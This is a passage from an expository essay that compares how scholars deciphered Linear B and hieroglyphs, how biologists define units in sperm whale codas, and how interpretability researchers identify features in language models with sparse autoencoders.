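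With 18 rhythms, five tempos, an optional ornament and three kinds of rubato (lengthening, shortening or steady), there are 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 possible combinations, of which at least 143 occur frequently. The most information that one coda could carry rises from log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, to log₂ 540, or 9.1 bits. Whales would reach these maximums only if they used every combination equally often and noticed every difference. Sharma and colleagues played no sounds back to the whales, so their inventory lists differences that analysts can measure but whales may not notice. They do report that whales match the durations of each other's overlapping codas, which suggests that the animals hear at least differences in duration.

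### The whale vowels and their critics

None of those features describes what a click sounds like. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025) compares clicks to the pulses of human vocal folds. In speech, the throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies of those pulses. The strengthened frequencies, called formants, differ between vowels, so *a* and *i* sound different even at the same pitch. The researchers propose that an air sac in the whale's head has a similar effect on clicks. A clue came from a network trained to imitate codas. The researchers removed the silences between clicks to hear the difference in sound between codas.

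The team started with 1,375 codas from whales wearing recording tags. Some, which the researchers named a-codas, had one formant below 10 kHz, at about 5,800 Hz. Others, named i-codas, had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. In 78% of codas every click was of the same kind, and in another 12% only one click differed, whereas random variation would be expected to mix the two kinds within a coda. Both kinds of coda appeared with the same click pattern. The researchers also describe rarer codas whose formants rise or fall, which they compare to diphthongs.

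The way the team established the categories has weaknesses. The team left out three whales that had no i-codas, on the grounds that they had few codas overall, so the finding that all ten remaining whales use both kinds is less impressive than it sounds. For each whale, the team also chose the software settings that best matched labels assigned by hand, which partly accounts for the 80% to 100% agreement between software and people.

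Biologists raised more basic objections in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. Luke Rendell, who has studied sperm whales for over 30 years, called the comparison to vowels "completely nonsense". Each click is several pulses in a row, which can create ripples in a recording that look much like formants. There is also no evidence that whales respond to the difference. Stephanie King suspected that the pattern reflects arousal. If so, the difference would be real but might be only a cue. Gašper Beguš replied that the same pattern appears in other laboratories' then-unpublished recordings, which were made with different equipment.

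The blog post *how articulate are the whales* reanalysed the data under other settings and found, contrary to its initial expectation, that the two categories persisted. In more than half of the settings tried, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same. The post still argues that the second peak is interference between sound that leaves the head directly and sound that bounces off the air sac, because no muscle could reshape a click lasting five milliseconds. Commenters pointed out that a whale would only need to change its anatomy between clicks or codas, so i-codas could be interference and still be under the whale's control.

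The 2025 paper has some evidence against a recording artefact. Two whales once wore tags at the same time, and both tags recorded nearly the same spectrum for one whale's codas. Depth is harder to rule out as an explanation because it correlates with the frequency of the spectral peak (0.59), but both kinds of coda occur at various depths.

*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes further patterns. According to the team's poster, 1+1+3 codas are a about as often as i, but several other click patterns are mostly a, so click pattern and vowel don't combine entirely freely. A-codas last longer than i-codas. In at least three of the four whales examined for duration, i-codas fall into a short group and a long group, which might call for another unit. When a whale switches between a and i, the first click of the new coda is more likely to be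 of the wrong kind. This could be because the whale has to adjust something, but a gradual physical change that it doesn't control could produce the same pattern.

The changes the team found near ships include more frequent a-codas, which Beguš described to National Geographic as perhaps a "first glimpse of meaning". A-codas and i-codas were also harder to tell apart in ship noise. An a-coda is defined as having only one formant and an i-coda has two, so if noise hid one of an i-coda's formants, an analyst would count it as an a-coda.

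### Letting a network find the call units

Hand-made inventories depend on who makes them. *Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements* notes that trained experts label the units of humpback song differently. Biologists increasingly use self-supervised encoders, networks that learn from unlabelled recordings, for instance by filling in hidden stretches of sound. The encoder turns each call into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups calls with similar lists. *TweetyBERT* applies self-supervised learning to birdsong so nobody has to label the syllables first. *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires* mapped over three million sounds from 29 species by similarity, although it first had to cut the recordings at pauses or at boundaries supplied with the data.

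These methods still require judgement. In *Rhythm of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) ran eight families of pretrained encoders on 1,952 codas and sorted the sounds into 12 forms of click and 32 forms of whole coda. At first, storing the same files in a different order changed the groups, so Sinha and Chavan began sorting the files the same way before each clustering. The groups are now reproducible, but they still depend on an arbitrary choice of order, and they state that reproducible groups needn't be biological categories.

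Their click forms seem to capture information that timing alone does not. Timing alone predicted the form of a whole coda with 14% accuracy, the mix of click forms alone with 10%, and both together with 26%. The gain from combining them was not reliable across the four independent groups of recordings, and some of the separation between click forms came from differences between recordings.

### Why single neurons are poor units

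The obvious unit in a network is the neuron, which here means one number in an activation. Neurons have clear boundaries, and nobody disputes how many there are. But a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

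The toy activations used earlier for *dogs* show how this can happen. The plural direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose another direction in the same dictionary, (0.8, −0.6, 0), stands for animals. At a strength of 5, plural adds (3, 4, 0) to the activation and animal adds (4, −3, 0). Someone who watches only the first neuron sees 3 for plural and 4 for animal, and would conclude that it responds to both. Each direction has one clear meaning, but neither lines up with a single neuron. Superposition makes the problem worse because there are more directions than neurons.

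Directions may not be the right units for everything either. Pierucci and colleagues list several other candidates, including curved surfaces and ordered sets of vectors. In one experiment they cite, models arranged the days of the week in a circle and used it for arithmetic. The real unit there is the circle, so a dictionary of directions can cover it with seven entries or 14, and neither number is more correct.

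### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

For an activation x, a sparse autoencoder gives each dictionary entry a strength fⱼ, zero or greater, and the weighted directions add up to a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active entries, and the researcher chooses λ to set how heavy it is. Directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. With a high λ, few entries are active and the reconstruction is rough. With a low λ, it is accurate but uses many entries, which makes it harder to interpret.

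This formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that any one text involves only a few of a network's real features, so that the dictionary with the lowest combined error and penalty will also be the true one. A small calculation shows how that can fail. The activation for *dogs* was (5, 2.5, 1), and three entries rebuilt it exactly, with strengths of 5, 2.5 and 1. The error is zero and the penalty is 8.5λ. If the dictionary gains a fourth entry in the same direction as that activation, roughly (0.88, 0.44, 0.18), that entry can rebuild it alone with a strength of 5.68, for a penalty of 5.68λ. Training will therefore favour a special entry for *dogs* over the general ones, as long as the dictionary has space for it. Newer designs that limit the number of active entries instead of penalising their strength have the same problem, since one entry uses less of the limit than three.

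### Splitting, absorption and the missing canonical list

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a dictionary of 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 entries, trained on the same model, had three: one mostly for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions nobody had thought to look for, as the third entry did. Similarly, an epigrapher may decide that a tail once dismissed as a variation in handwriting distinguishes two signs.

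Feature absorption does more harm. In the *dogs* example, the special entry already contains the plural direction, so the plural entry can stay at zero there while still being active on *cats* and *tables*. A researcher who reads the texts on which it is active will see only plurals and name it accordingly, without noticing the exception. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case, an entry that was active on words beginning with S but not on *short*, which had its own entry. A monitor that relied on such an entry would miss cases that the entry's name appears to cover. Researchers can't find these gaps by checking the texts on which an entry is active, so they also need to measure sensitivity, the subject of *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025).

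If there were one correct inventory, one would expect autoencoders of different sizes to converge on it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an autoencoder's dictionary entries form a complete list of indivisible units. To test completeness, they moved entries from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some entries improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so its dictionary had been missing information. To test indivisibility, they trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. Many entries broke down into combinations of more general ones. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists and Germany.

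Like dictionary size, an autoencoder's random starting values are an arbitrary choice that affects which features it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared large autoencoders that differed only in these values, and in one case the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their entries. The coda researchers had the same problem with file order, on a smaller scale. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that dictionaries also contain hidden redundancy and entries that mix several meanings.

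These results count against the claim that autoencoders find a model's canonical features. They don't show that the model has no natural units, just as three lists of Indus signs don't show that the scribes had no definite set in mind. Dictionary entries can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for another method or choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

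### How to prefer one inventory to another

| Criterion | Scripts | Animal calls | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | One scribe uses both shapes to write different words | Listeners respond differently to the two calls | Swapping two entries changes the output |
| Fit to new data | New inscriptions need few new signs | The groups fit calls left out of the analysis | The entries rebuild unseen activations |
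| Economy | Few signs, without merging different words | A few features that combine | Few active entries, usually with no charge for a large dictionary |
| Stability | Epigraphers agree | Experts or encoders agree | Different starting values and sizes agree |
| Plausible size | Known alphabets and syllabaries | What biologists know of the species | No accepted range |

Interpretability researchers already rely heavily on fit to new data, which is a weak criterion on its own because a larger dictionary nearly always fits better. *Unsupervised discovery of family specific vocal usage in the Mongolian gerbil* addresses the same problem by looking for the point where extra groups stop improving the fit to held-out calls by much. The gerbil researchers combined this with existing knowledge of how many kinds of call gerbils make and settled on 70 groups. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how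 many features a language model should have, so interpretability researchers can't use an expected number to choose a dictionary size, or use inventory size as epigraphers do.

Agreement with experts is also a doubtful standard for networks. *Deep audio embeddings for vocalisation clustering* (Best, Paris and colleagues, 2023) scored automatic call groups by how well they matched expert labels in eight datasets from six species. That makes sense if the experts are roughly right. In the corresponding test for a network, dictionaries full of familiar human concepts would score highest, whether or not the network divides things up that way.

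Contrast is the criterion most worth adopting. Linguists decide whether two sounds are different units in a language by looking for a pair of words that differ only in those sounds. Epigraphers can only use pairs that survive, but interpretability researchers can make their own. To check whether the split between base64 letters and digits affects the model's predictions, a researcher could replace the letter entry's contribution with the digit entry's and see whether the predicted next character changes. If it never changes across a wide range of texts, the two entries are, for practical purposes, variants of the same unit. An absorbed feature needs a different check, on texts where the general entry should be active but isn't.

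The autoencoder's formula defines economy too narrowly. Sharma and colleagues replaced a list of types with a few features that combine, while an autoencoder with a special entry for *dogs* does the opposite. One remedy is to add a penalty for each entry in the dictionary. The *dogs* entry lowers the loss by 2.82λ each time the word appears, so with a penalty of 100λ per entry, it would reduce the total loss only after 36 appearances. This would remove special entries for rare words but not for common ones. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, handle common words better. They train a small dictionary inside a larger one and require the small one to rebuild activations by itself, so its general entries have to stay active.

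Biologists also use order to define units. The review *Toward a Computational Neuroethology of Vocal Communication* reports that birdsong labels explain the sequences better when they are based partly on the order of the sounds than when they are assigned by hand. That is a reasonable way to choose units, but it is circular to then cite the orderly sequences as a discovery. Sinha and Chavan avoided this by grouping codas without using their order.

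Stability is the easiest criterion to apply, since it only requires running the method again with different starting values and numbers of units. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Music of the Deep*, varied the number of units by repeating their analysis with 16, 32 and 64 groups of codas. With finer groups, more transitions in the held-out recordings were absent from the training recordings, so some of the apparent variety in coda sequences came from how finely the researchers had divided the codas.

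## Working out structure from where units occur

Once researchers have a list of units, they can use distributional analysis to infer structure from where the units occur and what they occur with, even without knowing what any of them means. Ferrara and Tamburini place this analysis early in their six steps of decipherment and put sound values last, because a decipherer can find grammatical patterns without guessing how any sign sounded. Scholars of Linear B, for example, had worked out that many of its signs shared consonants or vowels before anyone knew that the tablets were in Greek.

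### Kober's endings

By the 1940s scholars knew that Linear B was probably a syllabary and that most of the tablets were lists. Small pictures of men, women, horses or swords stand beside the words, followed by numbers. Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, wanted to find out what kind of language the lists were in. According to *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970), a history by Ventris's closest collaborator, she asked whether words changed their endings, whether there was a regular way to form plurals, and whether the language had genders.

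Kober answered the last of these questions using the word for "total", which scholars could identify because it stands before the sum at the bottom of a list. She showed that it had two forms, one for men and one class of animals, the other for women, another class of animals, and swords. Since swords have no sex, their use with the second form shows that the language has grammatical gender. The same evidence settled which marks on the animal pictures meant male and which meant female, a point on which earlier scholars had disagreed.

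Kober's main discovery was that the ends of words changed depending on where the words appeared. *The Minoan Scripts* (Kober, 1948) describes words that have the form ABCD in one kind of list and ABCE in another, where each letter stands for a sign. In certain positions on a third kind of tablet, the same words appear as ABX. The changes were so regular that she could predict them. For over 70 years nobody could say exactly how she had found the pattern, until Davis and Bronzo (2023) reconstructed her method from her archive in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*.

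Kober inferred that signs C and X, which look nothing alike, probably begin with the same consonant. University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains the reasoning with the Italian word for "good", which is *buono* for a man and *buona* for a woman. A syllabary would spell these *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. Only the final vowel changes, but the scribe has to write a different sign for the whole syllable. Both signs contain the *n*, which belongs to the stem, the unchanging part of the word.

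The inference fails if the endings are separate words attached to a complete word. In Japanese, for example, *hito* ("person") becomes *hito-no* or *hito-wo*, and *no* and *wo* have different consonants. Ventris later rejected this possibility for Linear B because its nouns fell into several groups with different endings, whereas Japanese nouns all take the same set.

Kober arranged ten signs in a chart with five rows for consonants and two columns for vowels, without assigning sounds to the signs. In a footnote she listed the chart's three assumptions: that each sign stood for a consonant and a vowel, that the changing sign included the stem's last consonant, and that all the words changed in the same way. She wrote that the chart had "no validity" because she could prove none of these assumptions. But she added that if a larger chart made the same way turned out to be consistent, that might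 justify them.

According to Wheeler in *Charting the Unknown*, all ten signs were in the right places. Kober placed ten more in her notebook, most of them in pencil, much less accurately. She was also partly wrong about what the endings were for. She took the three forms to be grammatical cases, but the words turned out to be town names and the adjectives formed from them, like *Athens* and *Athenian*. Her inference about which signs shared a consonant still held, because it depends on where the stem ends, not on why the ending changes.

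### A grid from six words

Suppose scholars have numbered the signs of an undeciphered syllabary, and three words each appear in two forms, one in lists of men and the other in lists of women.

| | In lists of men | In lists of women |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 4-9-2 | 4-9-7 |
| Second word | 6-1-3 | 6-1-8 |
| Third word | 9-5-12 | 9-5-10 |

In the first word, only the last sign changes. If the stem ends in a consonant, signs 2 and 7 share that consonant. By the same reasoning, so do 3 and 8, and 12 and 10. The signs in each column may also share a vowel. If all three words form their masculine in the same way, as *buono* and *bello* do in Italian, 2, 3 and 12 end in the same vowel, and 7, 8 and 10 share another.

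| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant A | 2 | 7 |
| Consonant B | 3 | 8 |
| Consonant C | 12 | 10 |

If a new tablet lists men under the word 5-4-3, this grid predicts that the word for the corresponding women is 5-4-8. An epigrapher could check that without knowing any of the signs' sounds, and a few failures would suggest that the grid was wrong.

The grid also makes each guess about a sound affect the readings of other signs. If sign 2 is *no* and sign 8 is *ta*, then consonant A is *n*, vowel 1 is *o*, consonant B is *t* and vowel 2 is *a*. Sign 7 must therefore be *na* and sign 3 must be *to*. Two guesses give the full values of four signs and the vowels of the other two. A full grid of 15 consonants and five vowels has 75 signs but only 20 unknowns. A wrong guess will produce misreadings throughout the tablets, so the decipherer will probably notice it.

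### Ventris's grid

Michael Ventris, an architect, took up this method and gathered far more evidence for it. Using Emmett Bennett's reliable sign list, which appeared in 1951, he counted how often each sign stood at the start, middle and end of words. Three signs were very common at the start, and Ventris proposed that they were plain vowels. In a syllabary of this type, a vowel in the middle of a word is usually part of a consonant-and-vowel sign, but a word that begins with a vowel has to begin with a plain vowel sign, so these signs should cluster at the beginnings of words. This explanation was simpler than that of Arthur Evans, who excavated the Knossos tablets. Evans had thought that two of the signs looked like a throne and a double axe, and had guessed that they marked royal and religious words. All three signs turned out to be vowels.

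He found further links in spelling variants. In the numbering scholars now use, one long word appears both as 08-27-03-20-61 and as 08-27-11-20-61. Only the third sign differs, and scribes usually confuse signs that sound alike. Scholars now read 03 as *pa* and 11 as *po*. Chadwick compares this to working out a keyboard's layout from a bad typist's mistakes.

In August 1951 Ventris listed 159 words from the Pylos tablets whose endings seemed to change. He used the changes to find sets of signs that probably shared a consonant. He then compared masculine and feminine forms and found four signs that probably shared one vowel and four that probably shared another. These are now read *ro, so, jo, wo* and *ra, sa, ja, wa*, so he had grouped all eight correctly, including a pair he had marked as doubtful.

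Michael Ventris's Linear B grid of 28 September 1951 had five columns for vowels and 15 rows for consonants. One row contained signs 30, 52, 24 and 06, now read *ni, no, ne* and *na*. The row above it had three signs that start with *s* and one that was misplaced. That November he noticed that only certain signs ever came immediately before one common ending. If the ending always followed the same vowel, all those signs must contain that vowel. He put 11 signs in the column for it, and ten of them do have the vowel *e*.

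Ventris credited Kober with this approach. He said in a 1954 lecture that the grid rules out random guesses because every assumed value sets off a "chain reaction" along its row and column (quoted in Palaima 2017, *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*). But he was less disciplined than this suggests. Wheeler points out that nearly all his charts also had trial sounds on them, and Margalit Fox, a biographer of Kober, estimates that 70% of those in his first work note were wrong. He expected the language to resemble Etruscan and, in Palaima's account, kept forcing Etruscan values onto the signs until the last few months of the decipherment. In February 1952, his grid grouped the signs much more accurately than it assigned their sounds. He found most of the correct sounds a few months later, when he tried reading some of the words as names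 of Cretan towns.

### Word vectors and the geometry of features

Researchers have begun to automate this kind of analysis for scripts. The Long Now Foundation describes a neural network that sorted the signs of Cypro-Minoan, an undeciphered script from Cyprus, by their shapes and the signs around them. The network was trained on only about 200 inscriptions. When the researchers tested the method on a related script that scholars can read, it was right 70% of the time.

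Word vectors apply the same principle to whole languages. Word2Vec, a program released in 2013, gives every word a list of numbers and adjusts the lists to better predict which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. The program uses only information about neighbouring words, yet relations between words appear as regular differences between their lists. In the standard example, *king* − *man* + *woman* is close to *queen*.

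With toy vectors of two numbers, let *king* be (4, 1), *man* (1, 1) and *woman* (1, 3). Then *king* − *man* + *woman* is (4 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 3), or (4, 3), which is where *queen* should be. The four words form a grid like Ventris's, with *king* and *queen* in one row, *man* and *woman* in another, and columns for male and female, so the positions of any three predict the fourth. Real vectors fit this pattern less neatly. The usual test excludes the three starting words as answers, and Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that results depend heavily on that rule, since the word nearest to the sum is often one of them.

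Modern language models give a word different activations in different sentences, and researchers have found more varied shapes in these activations. Pierucci and colleagues cite work that recovered a sentence's grammatical tree from activations, and other work showing that categories form solid shapes with corners. Researchers have also recovered a hierarchy of emotions from models' predictions, which was more complex in larger models.

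The circle of weekdays that models use for arithmetic is perhaps the clearest example. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each is 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°, from the next. With Monday at 0°, Friday is at 205.7°. Adding five days is a turn of another 257.1°, to 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is Wednesday. A circle doesn't need the special rule for passing Sunday that a straight line would, which suggests that the representation is for adding days.

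Besides geometry, we can learn about features from which ones are active together. Suppose one feature is active in 10% of passages and another in 5%. If they were unrelated, both would be active in 0.5% of passages. If both are active in 4%, they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), by Yuxiao Li, Eric Michaud and colleagues, used co-occurrence to group the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that features in the same group also tended to lie near each other in the space of directions. Features for mathematics and code, for example, formed a region of their own. The same paper also found parallelograms of the *king* and *queen* type, which were much clearer after removing irrelevant differences such as word length.

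Co-activation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Two features can be active together because they concern the same topic, because one is a narrower version of the other, or because the autoencoder split one feature into two. Kober relied on substitution instead. Her signs C and X never fill the same place at once, but each appears where the other would if the word had a different ending. The features for Monday and Tuesday should behave similarly, since a single word is seldom both, but either can fill the same place in an otherwise identical sentence. Substitution identifies the sets of alternatives needed to build a grid, whereas co-activation mostly identifies topics.

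Structure of either kind can support predictions that a list of isolated features cannot. Someone who found six points on a circle with one gap would have good reason to look for a seventh, but could not tell from the shape that the points were days of the week or which one was Monday. Pierucci and colleagues similarly distinguish the form of a representation from whether people can put its content into words. A circle may be easy to measure even if nobody has a concept for what its points represent.

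### The permutation argument

The six-word grid shows exactly what distribution leaves open. Suppose somebody reveals that the six signs at the ends of the words stand for *no, na, to, ta, so* and *sa*, but not which is which. Without the grid, there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to assign them. The grid requires signs in a row to share a consonant and signs in a column to share a vowel. The three consonants can go to the three rows in six ways, and the two vowels to the two columns in two ways, which leaves 6 × 2 = 12 assignments. Here are two of them:

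| Sign | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | *no* | *na* | *to* | *ta* | *so* | *sa* |
| Second assignment | *ta* | *to* | *sa* | *so* | *na* | *no* |

Under both, signs 2 and 7 share a consonant, signs 2, 3 and 12 share a vowel, and every word changes its ending in the same way. The tablets are identical in either case, so more tablets with the same pattern would not show which is right. The grid eliminates 708 of the 720 possibilities but doesn't distinguish among the remaining 12. A complete grid of 75 signs reduces the number of possible assignments from about 10¹⁰⁹ to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ (160 trillion).

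In general, if rearranging the labels leaves the pattern unchanged, the pattern is no evidence for one labelling over another. Knowledge from outside the tablets would help, such as knowing that *o* is more common than *a* in some likely language or that one word is *Knossos*. In the example, learning that sign 2 is *no* and sign 8 is *ta* would reduce the 12 assignments to one.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more radical version in 1981. He showed how to reinterpret "a cat is on a mat" so that *cat* refers to cherries and *mat* to trees, with compensating changes elsewhere, while every sentence stays true or false as before. The new interpretation sounds absurd because it makes *cat* refer to different things depending on what else is the case in the world. David Lewis replied in 1984 that this absurdity counts against the interpretation, because some ways of grouping things are more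 natural than others, and words refer to the natural groups unless something prevents it. Decipherers rely on much the same assumption when they reject a reading that needs a new rule for every tablet. The assumption concerns what people are likely to mean, and it can't be derived from counting words.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place.

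The octopus handles small talk well. Then the person on the other island invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what *rope* and *coconut* refer to, so it can only send an encouraging reply that fitted earlier messages. Later a bear attacks the person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate. Because the octopus has had only the forms, they conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

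The argument combines a claim about understanding with a prediction about behaviour. The prediction has held up poorly, since language models now give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks. Those answers don't refute the claim about understanding, which is about what the words mean to the system. Current models aren't a clean test of that claim either, because companies have trained many of them on images and human feedback as well as text. Their training text also goes far beyond two people's messages and includes a great deal about bears.

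Some critics, including Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, reject the definition. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. People understand plenty of words that refer to nothing, or to things they couldn't identify. If they are right, the octopus could learn a good part of what *coconut* means from its connections with trees, milk and shells, though it still couldn't pick one out on a beach. The main dispute is whether the octopus would then be missing the meaning or only one part of it, and more data about models will not settle that.

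Another reply accepts the definition but disputes the number of permutations. Twelve assignments fit the six-sign grid because it is very symmetrical, and a whole language is not. Extra structure quickly removes alternatives, as the days of the week show. There are 5,040 ways to assign seven names to seven points on a circle. Knowing only which days are neighbours leaves 14 (seven rotations, each in two directions). If two neighbouring points also occur unusually often with the word *weekend*, they must be Saturday and Sunday in one order or the other, which leaves two labellings. Knowing which way *tomorrow* moves round the circle leaves one.

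This is a strong reply, but it treats *weekend* and *tomorrow* as already understood, when to the octopus they are two more unlabelled units. Rich structure can give every unit a unique position, so that swapping any two would be detectable. Linking those positions to the world still requires some knowledge of the world to compare them with. The octopus might manage this for days and numbers if it has noticed that the sea gets dark at regular intervals, but it would do worse with words for things it has never observed, such as coconuts.

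Experiments support a middle position. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how text-only models arrange colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours, and found a significant resemblance. So a system that has never seen colour can learn some of its structure from text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few examples that tied words to a simple world, such as the meaning of *left* on a grid written out in text. The largest model could then apply related words it had not been shown, such as *right*, while smaller ones struggled. This closely resembles the decipherment of Linear B, where the structure alone did not give the signs' sound values, but a few known values were then enough to obtain many others.

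Interpretability researchers are better off than the octopus because they can read the text that goes into the model. The permutation argument applies to them when they use only internal evidence, such as the angles between features or how often features are active together. Matching one model's internal geometry to another's has the same problem if neither has labels.

### Labels in pencil

Researchers usually label features in the opposite order to Kober, naming each one straight away and on its own. If somebody wrongly labels a feature "sarcasm", no other label in the dictionary has to change, so nothing exposes the mistake. In Ventris's grid, a wrong value for one sign would have produced nonsense in dozens of words.

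To apply Kober's discipline, researchers would first number each feature, as Bennett did for signs, and record its relations to other features before naming it. They would note which features replace it when one word in a sentence changes, which are active with it, and what shape they form. They would then name whole sets at once. If feature 812 is correctly named "Tuesday", the features on either side of it on the circle should be Monday and Wednesday, and a step in the same direction should have the same effect from every day. If the neighbours are instead active on March and May, either the label or the set is wrong.

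This approach has drawbacks. Kober's sorting, which the Long Now Foundation puts at 180,000 index cards, took years, and a large dictionary has far more features than Linear B has signs. Many features may also not belong to any tidy set. A feature for one programming error, for example, might not fit in any row or column. The texts on which it is active would then be the best evidence, and it would be unreasonable not to read them.

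Kober's caution had critics too. Steinherr complained that her articles left the impression that decipherment was hopeless with the material available, though scholars had already deciphered other scripts. In 1948 she had written of the facts still missing, "Until we have them, no conclusions are possible." Ventris, who deciphered the script, constantly drew conclusions, most of them wrong. Wheeler doubts that Kober would have guessed often enough to get as far as he did.

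But his wrong sounds did little damage, because he had built the grid from endings and spellings and could change every sound on it without moving a sign. Interpretability researchers could guess as freely if they kept names, marked as provisional, in one column and measured relations in another. The names become a problem when the analysis relies on them, for instance when researchers group features by the similarity of their labels and then report that features with similar meanings form groups.

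## Using anchors: bilingual texts, names and labelled examples

Besides his grid, Michael Ventris needed an anchor to tell which sounds were right. An anchor is a point where an unknown system can be matched to something people already understand. The most famous kind is a bilingual text. Names are often the most useful part of such a text, because translators usually keep the sound of a name when they would replace an ordinary word.

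### Royal names in hieroglyphs

French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone in Egypt in 1799. It carries a decree of 196 BC in Greek, in hieroglyphs and in demotic, a cursive Egyptian script. Scholars could read the Greek immediately, but they needed another 23 years to decipher the hieroglyphs. Much of the hieroglyphic text had broken off, and a translation doesn't show which signs go with which words. Jean-François Champollion counted 1,419 hieroglyphs in the surviving part and only 486 words in the matching Greek, so most signs could hardly stand for whole words.

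Scholars already suspected that the oval rings around some groups of signs, now called cartouches, marked royal names. Ptolemy is the only king named in the surviving hieroglyphs on the Rosetta Stone, and the English physician Thomas Young had tried matching the signs in that ring to the sounds of Ptolemy's name. One name is a weak check, because anyone can pair seven signs with seven sounds. In January 1822 Champollion saw a copy of the inscriptions on an obelisk from Philae, whose base names both Ptolemy and Cleopatra in Greek. One of the obelisk's rings matched Ptolemy's ring on the Rosetta Stone, so the other was probably Cleopatra's.

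| Name | Sounds Champollion gave the signs, in order |
|---|---|
| Ptolemy | p, t, **o**, **l**, m, y, s (the **p** also recurs below) |
| Cleopatra | k, **l**, e, **o**, **p**, a, t, r, a |

The signs for *l*, *o* and *p* appeared in both rings, each where the spelling required it. If those three signs had been placed at random among the nine positions in Cleopatra's name, the chance of all three being correct would have been 1 in 504 (9 × 8 × 7). The two names used different signs for *t*, which Champollion explained by supposing that two signs could share a sound, as *f* and *ph* do in English. The two names gave him values for 12 signs.

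With those values, another ring read *al?se?tr?*. Champollion recognised Alexander, spelled *alksentrs*, and learned the sounds of three more signs. But all of these rulers spoke Greek, and he still thought that Egyptians had used signs for sounds mainly to write foreign names. That September he received drawings from much older temples. One ring held a sun disk, an unknown sign and two signs for *s*. Champollion knew Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, in which the word for sun is *re*, and *re-?-s-s* suggested Ramesses. Another ring had an ibis, the bird of the god Thoth, followed by the same unknown sign and an *s*, which suggested Thutmose. Egyptians had therefore written their own kings' names partly by sound. A few Greek names had given Champollion his first sounds, and Coptic then helped him recognise words in the rest of the texts.

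### Town names in Linear B

Ventris had no bilingual text, so in early 1952 he started with three guesses about how signs were pronounced. Sign 08 was probably *a*, because it so often began words, and signs 06 and 37 looked like the signs for *na* and *ti* in the Cypriot syllabary, which scholars could read. On the grid, the row for *na* crossed the column for *ti* at sign 30, which therefore had to be *ni*.

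He then looked at some of the words that Alice Kober had found in three forms. They were common on the tablets from Knossos but absent from those at Pylos on the Greek mainland, as Cretan town names would be. One of them, 08-73-30-12, became *a-?-ni-?*. The harbour town near Knossos was called Amnisos, which a syllabary of this kind would spell *a-mi-ni-so*. That made sign 12 *so*, which gave its whole column the vowel *o*. Another word, 70-52-12, now read *?o-no-so*, and Ventris took it for Knossos itself, *ko-no-so*. He then identified other names, including Tylissos (*tu-ri-so*) and Phaistos (*pa-i-to*).

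Each name confirmed some values and added others, and Ventris could use the grid to extend every new value to signs that appeared in no town name. But the names didn't show what language the tablets were written in. Towns keep old names when their inhabitants change language, and Knossos is probably a pre-Greek name. Ventris found Greek when he applied the sounds to ordinary words. The two forms of "total" that Kober had identified came out as *to-so* and *to-sa*, close to the Greek for "so much", and the words for "boy" and "girl" came out as *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, early forms of *koros* and *kore*. In June 1952, when Ventris circulated the idea that the language was Greek, he called it a "frivolous digression".

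### Silver vessels and Linear Elamite

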